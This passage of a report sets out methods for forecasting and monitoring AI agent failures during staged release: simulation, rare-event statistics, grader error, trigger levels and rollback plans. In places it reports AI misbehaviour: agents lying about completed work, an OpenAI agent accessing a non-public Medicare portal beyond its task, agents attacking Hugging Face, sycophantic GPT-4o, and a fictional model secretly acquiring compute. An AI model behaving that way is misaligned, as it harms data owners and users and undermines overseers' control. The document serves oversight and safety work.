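Agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on what their tools return. To simulate an office agent that searches email, for example, the company needs mailboxes for it to search, but it cannot easily rebuild every customer's mailbox as it stood on a given day. If it lets an unreleased agent act on live mailboxes instead, it risks causing the harm it wants to forecast.

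Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools, working with about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only network services. To measure realism, they gave a third model one real and one simulated continuation and asked it which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

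In the same setting, simulated sessions with GPT-5.4 showed about as much misbehaviour as GPT-5.4's real sessions. This is evidence that the tools were realistic, but it doesn't test forecasting, because the simulation used the same model that had produced the original sessions. The researchers also made forecasts for a new model, GPT-5.5, but did not report how those turned out. OpenAI has since simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks with Astra, which drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That result ranks two models on programming work at OpenAI, but to set a predicted range for customers, a developer would need a rate per task on the customers' own kind of work.

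The method also regenerates only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns of chat. This may not hold for an office agent, because misreading an instruction early in a task can affect everything it does later.

A company launching its first product has no earlier conversations to replay. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. According to Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat missed by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That may be good enough for a chatbot, but Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or about completed work, than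 in the other categories. A company with a new agent would do better to record tasks during internal use and replay those.

### Failures too rare to sample

OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. The invented office agent's fourth stage covers 50 million tasks, so a failure with the same rate per task would occur about five times.

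*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates such risks from failures that nearly happened. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. The paper defines a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question. A prompt that never produced the behaviour in testing may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand.

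The more prompts users send, the more dangerous the worst of them is likely to be. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it approximately follows the formula

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = c + d × ln n

where ln is the natural logarithm and c and d are constants. The left side is a score that rises with the elicitation probability. The researchers fit the straight line to the ten highest scores in their test set and extend it to larger values of n. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line for many kinds of distribution, though not for all.

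Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk in size from 5 to 3, a factor of 0.6, and according to the formula it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in n, to 1.8 and then 1.08. The developer should therefore expect one prompt among 10,000 to work about 1.6% of the time, and one among 100,000 to work about 8% of the time, although the most effective prompt in the test worked only 0.1% of the time.

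Many prompts that are each unlikely to produce a harmful answer can also add up to a large risk. If users send 100,000 prompts and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk.

They tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000, and the combined risk from up to 500,000. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

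These results depend on the strong assumption that the prompts in the test and in later use come from the same distribution, which fails if attackers learn from refusals and change their approach. Ten prompts determine the line, so a few unusual ones can shift it. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because measuring every possible harmful answer would have taken far more computation. The longest extrapolation they checked covered about three orders of magnitude, while a widely used model may receive billions of prompts a day.

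Measuring the elicitation probability of even one prompt can take thousands of replies, and a test with few replies can miss a lot of harmful behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its single most likely reply to each. When it gave 10,000 replies to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

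To avoid generating so many replies, the researchers use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create a less safe version that often gives harmful answers. They then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 250 of 500 replies from the less safe version are harmful and their weights average 0.0002. The estimate for the original model is 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues found that the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

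The researchers also found that small changes in wording can matter a great deal. The model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but one of 25 paraphrases raised the chance to 19%. A developer that tests each dangerous request in only one wording therefore learns little about the risk from that request. When the researchers used 30% of their paraphrased prompts to predict the worst risk among the rest, the forecast was close. But they had divided the prompts at random, so most requests appeared in both parts, and forecasting for new requests would be harder.

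The method needs access to a model's weights, which its developer has but most outside auditors do not. Angell and colleagues have so far tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering. In a related technique, Pernice and Aranguri, researchers at MIT and the company Goodfire, mix a model with a less safe version of it in varying proportions, measure how often the mixtures comply with harmful requests, and extend the trend to the original model. They report that on one small model this needed up to 30 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling, but the trend is an observed pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

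These forecasts are most useful for judging whether a rare, severe failure is likely to happen at all. If the invented company expects a failure 5 times in 50 million tasks and could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true expected number lies between 0.5 and 50. That estimate may be enough to justify another safeguard, but it is too imprecise to serve as a predicted range.

### Turning a forecast into a range

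The invented company can simulate enough tasks to count out-of-scope actions, the more common failure. Suppose it replays 1 million recorded office tasks with the agent it plans to release and finds 20 out-of-scope actions, or 2 per 100,000 tasks. If the simulation matched the release perfectly, this figure would differ from the true rate only by chance, and the true rate would probably lie between 1.2 and 3.0 per 100,000. But OpenAI's results show that simulations also introduce errors, and a larger sample does not reduce them. The company has to widen the range to allow for these errors.

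It can do this with a Gamma distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate that cannot be negative. The distribution is set by two numbers, the *shape* and the *rate parameter*, and its mean is the first divided by the second. In this example, the shape is roughly the number of failures the evidence counts for, and the rate parameter is the number of tasks it counts for, in units of 100,000. If the simulation were given full weight, the shape would be 20 and the rate parameter 10. Dividing both by the same number greater than 1 keeps the mean at 2 and widens the range.

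The company can use past forecast errors to choose how far to widen the range. It has none of its own yet, so it uses the errors from the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4. The table compares four invented options. For each option, the last column counts how many of OpenAI's actual rates would have stayed below the upper end of the range if that end had been set at that option's multiple of each forecast.

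| Shape | Rate parameter | Central 95% range, per 100,000 tasks | Upper end as a multiple of the forecast | OpenAI's actual rates below that multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1.2 to 3.0 | 1.5 | 11 of 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.86 to 3.6 | 1.8 | 15 of 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.24 to 5.6 | 2.8 | 17 of 20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 to 7.4 | 3.7 | 19 of 20 |

A well-chosen upper end should exceed 97.5% of actual rates, which means 19 or 20 out of 20. By that standard, the first two options are much too narrow and the third is somewhat too narrow. The fourth has the right upper end, but its most probable rates are close to zero, which is hard to defend after 20 failures in the simulation. The company chooses a distribution with a shape of 2 and a rate parameter of 1 as its prior, which it will revise after each stage.

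Fifteen of OpenAI's 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the actual rate, and the other five were all underestimates. No actual rate fell below two-thirds of its forecast, so the lower end of the company's range, at about an eighth of the forecast, is lower than it needs to be. Low forecasts were especially inaccurate. OpenAI predicted rates below 3 per 100,000 in three categories, and in two of them the actual rate was more than three times the forecast. The company's own forecast of 2 is also this low. Twenty forecasts from one chatbot release are weak evidence about an office agent, so the company should replace them with its own record as soon as it has one.

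No option in the table adequately allows for a miss like the one on calculator hacking. With a shape of 2 and a rate parameter of 1, the chance that the true rate exceeds 20 per 100,000 is about one in 23 million, yet one of OpenAI's 20 forecasts was wrong by more than a factor of ten. The invented company could add a second distribution for the case where its simulation has failed, with, for example, a 5% weight and a mean of 20. It keeps the single distribution because that is easier to revise. It therefore still calculates its exposure budget with a rate of 20 per 100,000 and uses the prior only to state what it expects to see.

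If errors occur independently, combining the prior with the chance variation in counts gives the probability of exactly k out-of-scope actions in the first stage of 100,000 tasks:

P(k) = (k + 1) ÷ 2^(k + 2)

The formula gives a predicted range of 0 to 7 errors. If the company knew the rate was exactly 2, the range would be 0 to 5. Uncertainty about the rate also raises the chance of no errors in the first stage from about one in seven to one in four, and the chance of 8 or more from about 0.1% to 2%.

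## Choosing indicators and setting trigger levels

The invented company has predicted 0 to 7 out-of-scope actions in its first stage of 100,000 tasks. Before the stage begins, it has to decide exactly what it will count, who will check the count, and what number will require it to respond.

### What makes an indicator usable

A usable indicator changes before serious harm occurs. The developer can measure it at every stage and knows how long an event takes to appear in the count. Most quantities fail to meet at least one of these requirements, as the options for the office agent show.

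| Possible indicator | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from users | Cover problems the company did not think of | Arrive late, and only for errors that users notice |
| Actions that users undo | Appear within minutes | Users also undo correct actions when they change their minds |
| Attempts that the permission system blocks | Occur before any harm | Disappear once users grant the permission |
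| Completed out-of-scope actions | Measure the failure itself | Are rare, and some harm has already happened |
| Share of tasks with a complete log | Shows whether the other counts are reliable | Does not measure any failure |

Blocked attempts would give the most sensitive warning. Suppose the agent tries to use a permission it lacks 20 times per 100,000 tasks, ten times as often as it completes an out-of-scope action. The company sets each indicator's trigger level to give a false alarm about once in 200 stages. If both rates double, blocked attempts will reach their trigger level 88% of the time, and completed actions only 11% of the time. But blocked attempts also depend on which permissions users withhold. If a later stage lets the agent send mail by default, the count will fall even though the agent has not improved. The company therefore uses blocked attempts as an early warning within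 a stage, and completed out-of-scope actions to compare one stage with the next.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents, recommends measuring the process as well as the outcome. Its examples include how often an agent violates a constraint and how completely the system records the agent's steps. Completeness needs its own trigger level because if a fault stops the system from logging 30% of tasks, the number of recorded errors will drop by about 30%, and the company could mistake the drop for an improvement.

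Lonkar (2026) warns in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that an average score can hide a rare catastrophe, and recommends separate limits for such events. The invented company therefore sets a trigger level of one for serious incidents, such as a payroll file sent to a stranger. It needs statistics only for the small errors that it can tolerate in limited numbers.

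### Errors in the grader

People cannot read 100,000 tasks in ten days, so the company uses a language model as a grader to flag suspected out-of-scope actions. If the grader wrongly flags only 0.01% of correct tasks, it will raise about 10 false flags in the first stage. Even if it also catches both of the expected real errors, about 10 of its 12 flags will be wrong, because correct tasks are so much more common than errors.

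Reviewers therefore have to check each flag before it counts. At ten minutes each, the first stage's 12 flags take two hours. If the rates stay the same, the fourth stage will produce 6,000 flags and 1,000 hours of checking. The company has to hire or train enough reviewers for this work before the stage opens, because a backlog lengthens the response time in the exposure budget.

To estimate what share of errors the grader misses, the company can plant errors in copies of real tasks and see how many the grader flags. Checking the flags does not reveal missed errors, and reading a random sample of unflagged tasks would hardly help, since even if the grader had missed every error, a reviewer would have to read about 50,000 tasks to find one. Planted errors test the grader only on kinds of error that the company has thought of.

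Lonkar simulated what happens when a grader is too generous. In each of 3,000 runs, a system proposed ten updates to itself. About half were improvements, and the rest made the system worse by 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. The rule accepted an update if it was clearly better by at least 0.05. When the grader overrated every update by 0.25, a harmful update looked like a gain of 0.15, and the rule accepted at least one of these in 2,997 runs. Lonkar then measured the grader's bias on a separate sample, using a more reliable procedure, and subtracted it. With this correction, the rule accepted no harmful updates.

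The correction works only if the separate sample resembles the tasks that matter. In another simulation, the grader overrated updates by 0.05 on the sample and by 0.25 in the real test, and the corrected rule accepted a harmful update in every run. The office agent's company could make this mistake by checking its grader on simple requests from its own staff and then relying on it to grade work in the shared mailboxes of large customers.

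### Two trigger levels for the first stage

The formula for exactly k errors, summed from n upwards, gives the chance of n or more errors in the first stage under the company's prior:

P(n or more) = (n + 2) ÷ 2^(n + 1)

For n = 7 this is 9/256, or 3.5%, and for n = 11 it is 13/4096, or 0.3%. The company decides that 7 confirmed errors will start a review and 11 will stop the release. Seven is the highest count in the predicted range, so the review begins one error before the count exceeds the forecast. Starting that early is reasonable because a review takes little work and does not interrupt users.

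These percentages are how often the company expects to reach each level, given its uncertainty about the rate. The company also needs to know each level's *power*, the chance of reaching it if the agent is worse than forecast. If errors occur independently, the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, gives the following figures.

| True rate per 100,000 tasks | Chance of reaching 7 (review) | Chance of reaching 11 (stop) |
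|---|---|---|
| 2 (as forecast) | 0.5% | less than 0.001% |
| 4 | 11% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 69% | 18% |
| 12 | 95% | 65% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99% |

An agent with four times the forecast error rate would thus have a 31% chance of passing the first stage without a review. It would also usually stay below the stop level, but the company chose that level for an error rate of 20 per 100,000 tasks, the worst that its tests had not ruled out. At that rate and 10,000 tasks a day, the agent would reach 11 errors after five or six days on average, and the company could stop it well before the end of the stage.

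Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, calls an approval test statistically sound if its chance of accepting an unacceptable system stays below a stated figure. Suppose the company sets that figure at 5% and approves the agent if it makes fewer than 7 errors. The test is then sound if "unacceptable" means 12 or more errors per 100,000 tasks, but not if it means 8. To detect a rate of 8 reliably, the company needs more tasks. The second stage has 500,000, which should produce about 10 errors at the forecast rate and 40 at a rate of 8. A trigger level of 25 errors would distinguish the two rates almost perfectly.

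The figures in the table also assume that reviewers have checked every flag. If the company set its trigger on raw flags to save reviewers' time, it would expect 12 flags at the forecast rate and 18 at a rate of 8. To keep false alarms about as rare as in the table, it would have to set the review level at 22 flags. An agent with a rate of 8 would reach that level only 20% of the time, compared with 69% for confirmed errors. A change in the grader could also cause an alarm by itself. If the grader's false-positive rate doubled to 0.02%, the expected number of flags would rise to the review level of 22 even if the agent behaved as forecast.

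Missed errors also reduce the power if the grader catches a smaller share of errors in the release than in the simulation. If that share is half as large, a true rate of 8 will look like 4, and the chance of a review will fall from 69% to 11%.

Errors may also come in groups. Lonkar points out that several cases from one user's session are not independent, and that treating them as independent understates the uncertainty. Suppose each faulty setting in an office causes four errors before somebody notices. The average can still be 2 errors per 100,000 tasks, but two faulty settings are now enough to trigger a review, and the chance of a false alarm rises from 0.5% to 9%. The company could count separate causes instead of errors, and keep a second limit on total errors so that one cause cannot produce hundreds of them unnoticed.

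### False alarms and missed alarms

Lowering the review level to 5 would raise the chance of catching a rate of 8 from 69% to 90%. If the forecast is exactly right, it would also raise the chance of an unnecessary review from 0.5% to 5%. Which level is better depends on how serious each mistake would be.

Suppose a review takes three days of staff time. If the company fails to detect a rate of 8 and opens the second stage, it can expect 30 more errors than it planned for, each taking a day to fix. A review that would find the fault is then worth doing if there is at least a 10% chance that the fault exists.

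To keep the calculation simple, the company considers only two possible rates, 2 and 8. Before the stage begins, it gives the higher rate a 1% chance. Seven errors are about 41 times as likely at a rate of 8 as at a rate of 2, so a count of 7 raises that chance to 29%, while a count of 6 raises it only to 9%. With these invented costs, the review should begin at a count of 7. If each error took three days to fix, the review should begin at 6.

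Stopping the release deprives customers of a service they rely on, so the company should require stronger evidence to stop it than to start a review. Frequent false alarms also do harm that is harder to quantify, because staff who have investigated five alarms without finding a fault are likely to examine the sixth less carefully.

A cautious rule can also keep good updates from users. Lonkar's corrected rule accepted no harmful updates, but it accepted only 53% to 76% of the beneficial ones with 5,000 observations for each measurement, and all of them with 20,000. A developer that finds its trigger levels too strict can therefore collect more evidence instead of loosening them.

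### Repeated looks at the data

The first stage lasts ten days at 10,000 tasks a day, and the company will look at the count every day. Daily checks do no harm as long as the company compares the running total with the fixed levels of 7 and 11. The total never falls, so if it reaches 7 on any day, it will still be at least 7 on the last day.

False alarms become more likely when an analyst calculates a new limit at each look. Suppose the analyst checks every evening whether an error count this high would have less than a 5% chance at the forecast rate, given the number of tasks so far. Two errors on the first day would trigger an alarm, as would three by the fourth day. A single check on day 10 would have a 1.7% chance of a false alarm. Checking every evening through day 10 raises that chance to 8.2%, because a high count could occur by chance at any of the ten checks.

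A fixed level avoids this but delays the response. Four errors on the first day would be strong evidence of a fault, yet the company would take no action until the total reached 7. A sequential test lets the company respond early without raising the false-alarm rate. It can use a one-sided version of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

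1. It chooses two rates to compare, here 2 and 8 errors per 100,000 tasks.
2. After each day it calculates how many times more likely the results so far are at the higher rate than at the lower one. For k errors in t hundred thousand tasks, this ratio is 4^k × e^(−6t).
3. It raises an alarm if the ratio reaches 100.

Each error multiplies the ratio by 4, because errors are four times as frequent at the higher rate. Each day's 10,000 tasks multiply it by about 0.55. Suppose the agent makes two errors on the first day, one on the second and two on the third. The ratio rises to 8.8, then 19, then 169, and the company raises the alarm on the third evening, after only five errors.

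If the true rate is 2, the expected value of the ratio is 1 at every point. A theorem by Jean Ville implies that the ratio then has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, however often the company checks it. The company can calculate the limits before the stage begins.

| Day | Analyst's limit, recalculated each evening | Limit under the sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 errors | 4 errors |
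| 2–3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 5–6 | 4 | 6 |
| 7–8 | 5 | 7 |
| 9 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 |
| **Chance of a false alarm in the whole stage, at a rate of 2** | **8.2%** | **0.3%** |

If the true rate is 20, the sequential test raises an alarm within three days 72% of the time, compared with 39% for the fixed level of 7. If the true rate is 8, the sequential test is less likely than the fixed level to raise an alarm by the end of the stage (59% compared with 69%). The company can use both and start a review whenever either raises an alarm, and the combined chance of a false alarm at the forecast rate stays below 1%.

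Watching many indicators creates the same problem as checking one indicator many times. If the company tracked 20 independent failure modes and gave each a 3.5% chance of starting a review, it would expect at least one review in about half of its first stages. It can accept this, since reviews take little effort, or set a higher trigger level for each indicator.

A developer that tests a series of updates also needs to limit its errors over the whole series. Lonkar does this with an error budget, a total allowance for wrong acceptances, and each test uses part of it. Each test's share shrinks with the square of its place in the series, so the tenth test gets a hundredth of what the first gets. In his planning example, with three measures and a total budget of 5%, the first test needs about 85,000 observations per measure and the hundredth about 232,000. Automated tests can feasibly collect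 that many, but having people judge each case would be very expensive.

### Delay between an event and its discovery

All these calculations assume that an error enters the count on the day it happens. If reviewers take three days to confirm each error, the count on day 10 covers only the first seven days. At a true rate of 8, the chance that the count has reached 7 by day 10 then falls from 69% to 33%. If the company knows about the delay, it can correct for it by waiting until day 13 to decide on the next stage. It can measure the delay by planting a harmless out-of-scope action in a test account and timing how long reviewers take to find it.

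OpenAI discovered one serious incident almost two months after it happened. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, it gave an experimental model the task of researching public spending on medicines. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model gained access to a non-public part of the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

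| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address of the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |

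OpenAI found the incident by reviewing its own records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as Information Age reports. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the company began looking for other affected organisations after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The information was already in the records, but apparently no routine check had picked it up, and without the July attack the delay might have been longer. The incident happened outside any public release, so limiting the number of users would not have helped. A developer that wants to count such events during internal use has to search its logs for them continuously.

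In the invented example, a 54-day delay would make the first stage useless, because the stage lasts only ten days and would end with a count of zero. At 50,000 tasks a day and the worst plausible rate of 20 out-of-scope actions per 100,000 tasks, the agent would take about 540 such actions before the company knew of the first, compared with 30 under the three-day response in the exposure budget.

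The first assessment of an incident may also be too mild. In an email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but IT-Online's account of the later statement lists credentials among the material the model retrieved. A developer should therefore apply the trigger for serious incidents while the facts are uncertain, and lower the classification later if the evidence allows. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry in October that it was better to inform others "even with partial information". He also promised more monitoring during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

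### Fixing the criteria before the stage

The false-alarm rates and power calculated above hold only if the company chooses its trigger levels before it sees the results. For this reason, Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, proposes publishing success criteria in advance.

Lonkar's November 2026 paper applies the rule to agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools. In his procedure, a proposed update must first pass tests on fresh data. It then runs as a canary, with limited traffic or permissions, and becomes permanent only if it meets criteria the developer fixed before the canary began. The developer must also state what result will stop the canary and who has the authority to stop it. The agent may not change itself while the canary runs, because the developer would be observing a different system from the one it tested. If staff check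 the results repeatedly, they need a sequential test or a fixed limit, because an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a single look.

The same rules suit the office agent. If the company changes the agent's instructions on day 6, it should restart the error count, because the errors from the first five days came from an earlier version of the agent. Alenezi notes that a system can also drift out of its acceptable range as the world around it changes, even if nobody alters the system, so the trigger levels have to stay in force after the last stage has opened. Lonkar's procedure as a whole is supported by argument and simulation. He has not tried it on a working agent and calls such a trial the next priority.

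Numerical levels cover only what the developer has decided to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated evaluations looked good before the launch. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gave it to a small number of users and compared the results. But some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

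OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and no rule for what to do when testers were uneasy but the measurements were good. The evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' doubts against the other results at the last moment, decided to launch, and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers.

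The A/B test was probably a poor check for this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it used the same kind of ratings to judge such tests. If users tend to approve of flattery, a more flattering model would do well in both training and testing. OpenAI admitted in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. An indicator that was also a training target can improve while the behaviour it is meant to measure gets worse.

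The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. OpenAI detected the problem fairly quickly, but it had already replaced the old version for everyone.

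OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to act on testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good. It did not say how many testers must object or how serious their objections must be. Such thresholds are hard to set because testers will find something odd in almost any new model, and a developer that waited for all of them to be satisfied might never release anything.

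A developer can also set a trigger level for testers' concerns. Suppose the invented company has ten testers who work separately, and each has a 10% chance of reporting a concern about an acceptable agent. The company would delay 26% of acceptable versions if two reports were enough to delay the launch, but 7% if it required three. A fault that each tester had a 50% chance of noticing would still produce three or more reports 95% of the time. A false alarm at this stage would require some extra testing, but no customer would be using the new version yet.

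## Agreeing the response actions in advance

The invented company will act when errors reach the trigger level of 11. It also has to decide what it will do and who will do it, and judge whether the action will work. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave the first full treatment of these questions for advanced AI in *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They found very little earlier public work on what a developer should do when a model proves dangerous after release.

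One approach adapts the way cybersecurity teams handle incidents. The developer first prepares tools, triggers and a written plan, then monitors the model and investigates alarms. If an alarm is real, the developer contains the damage, repairs the cause, restores the service and reviews what went wrong. Containment is often much faster than repair. A developer can close an account in a minute, but changing a model to stop it giving a dangerous answer takes longer, and the developer must then check that the change has not caused new faults.

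The framework is a proposal, illustrated with fictional cases, and it applies only while the developer controls access to the model. It leaves open who should have authority to act, which actions software should start automatically, and what a developer must show before restoring a model. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), includes the same actions in a layered defence, as a response to dangers that testing before release missed. In 2026, researchers added experiments on rollback, and OpenAI and Anthropic each described suspending a model.

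### The range of actions

The table lists the actions the office agent's company can take, from mildest to strongest. The times are rough and assume that the company hosts the agent itself and has prepared each action.

| Action | How fast it works | Cost to users | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the stage: admit no new users and do not open the next stage | At once | New customers wait | Errors among present users |
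| Increase review | Hours, if trained reviewers are free | Delays, if people check actions before they take effect | Errors that reviewers see only afterwards |
| Lower the volume | Minutes | Queues and tighter limits | A single severe error |
| Remove a tool or permission | Minutes | Loss of one function | Errors made with the remaining permissions |
| Restrict users | Minutes, if the company can tell users apart | Excluded users lose the service | Errors among the remaining users, and attackers who take over their accounts |
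| Roll back | Minutes to hours | Loss of improvements, and perhaps of recent work | Faults that the earlier version shares |
| Suspend the system | Minutes to hours | Everyone loses the service | Harm already done |
| Notify authorities or affected people | Hours to days | Those affected have to protect themselves | The failure itself, though others can limit the harm |

Lowering the volume mainly gives the company more time. If it halves the daily number of tasks, errors per day also halve, but the stage lasts twice as long. Unless the company uses the extra days to find the fault, it can expect the same total number of errors by the end of the stage.

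Restricting users works only if the remaining users' accounts are secure. In one fictional case in *Deployment corrections*, a company considers keeping its model available only to approved customers during a wave of attacks, but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. In another case, a developer shuts down a model that has secretly acquired extra computing power, and does not bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that model could do the same.

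A company does not have to work through the list in order. After a serious incident it may need to suspend the system immediately, and it can notify people while taking any other action. O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend low trigger levels for mild measures and high ones for drastic measures, and advise developers to contact customers starting with those whose safety depends on the service. They also expect shutdowns to become harder as more businesses build on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either.

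### What the company has to prepare

A rollback needs an earlier version that still works. Alenezi explains that a system's behaviour depends on its code, data, prompts and computing environment as well as its model. To reproduce an earlier state, the developer has to preserve all of these together. Suppose the office agent's new version stores appointments in a format that the old version cannot read. After a rollback, the old agent might book meetings on top of them. The company therefore has to keep the data compatible or prepare a way to convert it back. *Statement 36*, guidance for Australian government agencies on releasing and rolling back AI systems, also recommends a strategy that safeguards data and limits its corruption.

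*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested rollback on simulated robots that received new versions of their skills. After an update, the researchers introduced disturbances such as noisy sensors and delayed motors. Rollback returned the system to a safe working state in about 80% of attempts. The researchers estimate that the figure would have been 58% if they had not checked, before activating each version, whether the system could recover from that version failing. They calculated the 58% from logs of the full procedure, not from a separate experiment.

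An update can break the rollback procedure. Qin and colleagues describe a new robot grasping skill that succeeds more often but skips an optional alignment check that the rollback depended on. Office software has no motors or grippers, so its success rate could be quite different. The company can still adopt the same rule and test the rollback before it opens a stage.

The company can also prepare a milder response than a full rollback. Qin and colleagues distinguish between removing a version at once, letting it run on live inputs without giving it control, and confining it to lower-risk settings. If the office agent fails mainly in shared mailboxes, the company could withdraw it from those and leave it in personal ones.

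Customers also need a substitute to use while a model is restricted. For the office agent, this may be the customer's ordinary mail program. Where an interruption could injure someone, O'Brien, Ee and Williams want the developer and the customer to agree beforehand whether an earlier model, conventional software or human operators will take over. They also recommend that contracts give the developer the right to restrict its model and exempt such restrictions from guaranteed service times. Otherwise a developer might restore a dangerous model early to avoid breaking a contract.

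The plan must name the person who decides, and a deputy. In the fictional case of the model that acquires computing power, the trouble begins at one in the morning, when the chief executive and the head of information security are asleep. The security team's leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without waking them, because the plan already gives the team leader that authority.

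Some organisations give more people the power to stop work. On Toyota's production line, any worker can pull a cord that halts production. During the COVID-19 vaccine trials, either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial, but restarting it required an investigation by the board and a review by regulators. The office agent's company can similarly let any reviewer pause the agent but allow only the release manager or a deputy to restart it. Restarting needs the stricter rule because an unjustified restart exposes users to the fault again, which is worse than losing some hours of service to an unnecessary pause.

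A rehearsal shows whether these arrangements work together. Suppose the company plants a harmless out-of-scope action on a Friday evening while the release manager is away. Reviewers confirm it after 30 hours. The decision to respond takes another 58 hours because nobody has told the deputy that she may make it, and withdrawing the permission takes 2 more. The total is 90 hours, but the exposure budget allows only three days, or 72 hours. At 10,000 tasks a day and the worst plausible rate of 20 errors per 100,000, the company would expect 7.5 errors instead of 6 before it withdrew the permission. It can correct this by briefing the deputy.

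One successful rehearsal of a rollback is weak evidence that the next will succeed. If rollbacks worked only 80% of the time, as in the robot simulations, the company would need 14 successes in a row before such a run became unlikely (about a 4% chance). The company should also vary the rehearsals, for example by holding some during busy hours or with a tool out of service. Because a rollback may still fail, the company needs a stronger action to fall back on, usually suspension.

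### Automatic actions and human decisions

*Statement 36* recommends that agencies define critical failures in advance and have software automatically restore the last stable version when one occurs. People should analyse any other failure and decide what to do. Each agency has to decide for itself which failures count as critical.

Automatic action is better when harm builds up faster than people can respond. O'Brien, Ee and Williams give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in less than an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. People should make the decision if the evidence is ambiguous, if nobody foresaw the failure, or if the action would itself do serious harm. Security staff may also want to delay a visible response so that an intruder does not realise they are watching.

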